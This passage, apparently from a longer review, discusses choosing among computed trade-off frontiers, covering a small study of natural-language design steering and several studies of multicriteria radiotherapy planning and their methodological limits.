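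People may also value control separately from ease. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), 12 participants tried two ways of steering a search for interface designs. Eight preferred giving instructions in ordinary language, but participants generally felt more in control with the other method. The study is too small to show which method most designers would prefer, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur 39% of the time if people were equally likely to prefer either.

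### Radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy is one field where specialists routinely choose from computed frontiers. A plan must deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing nearby organs, and lowering the dose to one organ often raises the dose to another. In conventional planning, a planner sets target doses and weights, runs an optimiser, inspects the result and adjusts the settings, often many times.

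Multicriteria radiotherapy planning software computes a library of efficient plans in advance and lets the user blend them with sliders. The dose at each point in the body is proportional to the beam intensities, so an equal mix of two plans delivers the average of their doses. If the objectives are convex, the mix is no worse on any objective than the average of the two plans' scores. A modest library can therefore approximate the whole frontier.

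In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans* (2015), Kierkels, Visser and colleagues had novices use multicriteria software to make new plans for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Two expert oncologists rated these and the original clinical plans without knowing which was which. Kierkels and colleagues concluded that the software let novices produce high-quality plans efficiently. The comparison also involved two different commercial planning systems, so the frontier was not the only difference.

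In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians moved along the frontier themselves to choose plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. The original plans for these patients had also come from multicriteria software, so the study tests whether physicians can do the planning rather than whether a frontier improves on planning by hand.

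A hospital can also use a frontier to set its preferences once for many patients. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* describes a trial of this approach for prostate cancer at two institutions. At each, staff explored trade-offs for 10 patients to calibrate an automatic planner, then tested it on 20 others. The automatic plans were markedly better than the clinical ones on most measures. Because the test patients were not used for calibration, the results are less likely to overstate how well the planner works.

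These studies compare plans by calculated doses or doctors' ratings, so they do not show whether patients live longer or have fewer side effects. The approach also has practical drawbacks. *Evaluation of an automated knowledge based treatment planning system* notes that building the library takes time, choosing from it requires experience, and some software needs a further step to turn the chosen plan into one the machine can deliver.

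That evaluation tested a rival system that automatically produces one plan per patient instead of a frontier to choose from. For head and neck cancer, the system spared healthy organs better than manual planning did, and experienced oncologists preferred its dose distributions. Showing that plans chosen from a frontier beat manual plans is therefore not enough to show that the choice helps, because the manual plans may be inefficient. A fairer test would compare a plan that a doctor chooses from the frontier with an efficient automatic plan.
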